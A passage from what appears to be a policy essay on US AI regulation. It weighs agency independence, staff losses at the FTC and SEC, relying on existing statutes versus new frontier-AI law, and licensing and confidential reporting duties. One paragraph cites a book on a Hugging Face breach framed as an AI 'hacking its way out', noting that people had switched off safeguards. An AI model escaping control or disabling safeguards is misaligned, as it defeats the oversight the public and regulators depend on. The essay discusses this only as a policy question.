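The decision also means that Congress probably cannot protect the leaders of an independent AI regulator from dismissal if the agency writes rules or brings cases. On the same day, the Court upheld that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that a commission could not act without members of both parties. Such a requirement might also prevent the agency from acting in an emergency.

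### Staff and expertise

Agencies have been losing staff while AI companies grow. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had begun the fiscal year with about 1,300 employees, who handle mergers, fraud and privacy as well as AI, and was heading for about 1,100. The SEC's staff fell from about 5,000 to 4,200 in the year to May 2025. The FDA planned to cut about 3,500 jobs that spring, and the CFPB, which had about 1,700 employees, has lost many of them.

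These totals don't show how many people can evaluate a frontier model, and no agency appears to publish that number. LawAI considers the Department of Health and Human Services poorly placed to regulate frontier models in general, but thinks it might be able to regulate specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing.

Some of the government's expertise is outside the agencies that bring cases. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the June order provides for a classified process to test models and decide which ones its voluntary framework covers. An FTC lawyer might not be able to use the results in a public lawsuit.

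The Defense Production Act offers a partial solution by letting agency heads hire experts outside the normal civil-service process and pay them more. It also allows the government to train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, though LawAI found that no such unit was active in 2024.

Even a specialized agency can move more slowly than AI developers. After the export bureau restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones that it could still sell to China. The bureau restricted those too a year later. LawAI cites this as an example of speed, and it is fast for federal rulemaking, but it is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Google released four AI models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026.

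### The case for relying on old statutes

The best argument for the old statutes is that general rules stay useful when technology changes. A ban on deception that applied to patent medicines now applies to chatbots. By contrast, Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing, a threshold that could quickly have become outdated. Colorado replaced its AI act before the act's main duties took effect.

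Lawmakers may also misunderstand a new danger. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A law written that summer might have focused on stopping "rogue" models and given too little attention to the people who had switched off the safeguards.

Experienced regulators also have the advantage of expertise that a new AI agency would have to build. The FDA knows how to judge a clinical trial, and banking examiners know how lenders make decisions. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) wanted the government to start by vigorously enforcing the laws it already had.

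*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If lobbyists weakened the federal duties and left the override in place, the public could have less protection than it has now.

These arguments are strong for products that people already use, but weaker for the cells marked "None", where regulators have no law to enforce. Even supporters of the old statutes have accepted this. In 2024 the Center for American Progress urged agencies to use every tool they had, but added that new risks would sometimes need new federal responses.

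### The case for new law

The case for new law is strongest for irreversible harms. Mark and Scher note that the government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. Regulators could learn from that disaster because air travel, and the people who depended on it, survived. The first disaster with a far more capable AI system might not leave regulators a chance to learn from it.

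*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group ARI in August 2026, argued that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This appears right for the United States. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans, but a company can comply with a weak plan. ARI wants government standards, tests before release, independent checks and a defined procedure for stopping a dangerous model. It would let federal law replace state law only within the narrow area Congress chose to regulate.

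Developers would benefit from clear legislation too. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw two models under a standard it could not read in advance. A statute could set the standard, give the company a hearing and let a court review the decision. It would also remove most of the doubt about the agency's authority that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine create, because the agency would no longer be relying on a broad reading of an old law.

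The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, instead of particular models or uses. Banks and insurers already work under similar rules. The approach suits research inside a company especially well, because the duties would apply whether or not the company released a model. Its supporters would still have to decide which companies to include, and a small developer that the rules might not cover could one day build a dangerous model.

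Defining "adequate" is the hardest problem. Researchers disagree about how to test for some of the most serious dangers, so a license could give false assurance or block a harmless model. Mark and Scher, who favor licensing, admit that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. These are good reasons to hesitate over a full licensing system.

Concerns about premature rules are much weaker reasons to oppose a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report periodically and confidentially on unreleased models, and that an agency be able to adjust the requirements as it learns more. Reporting would not stop a dangerous project by itself. But people who fear premature rules have a particular reason to support it, because lawmakers need the information to write better rules.
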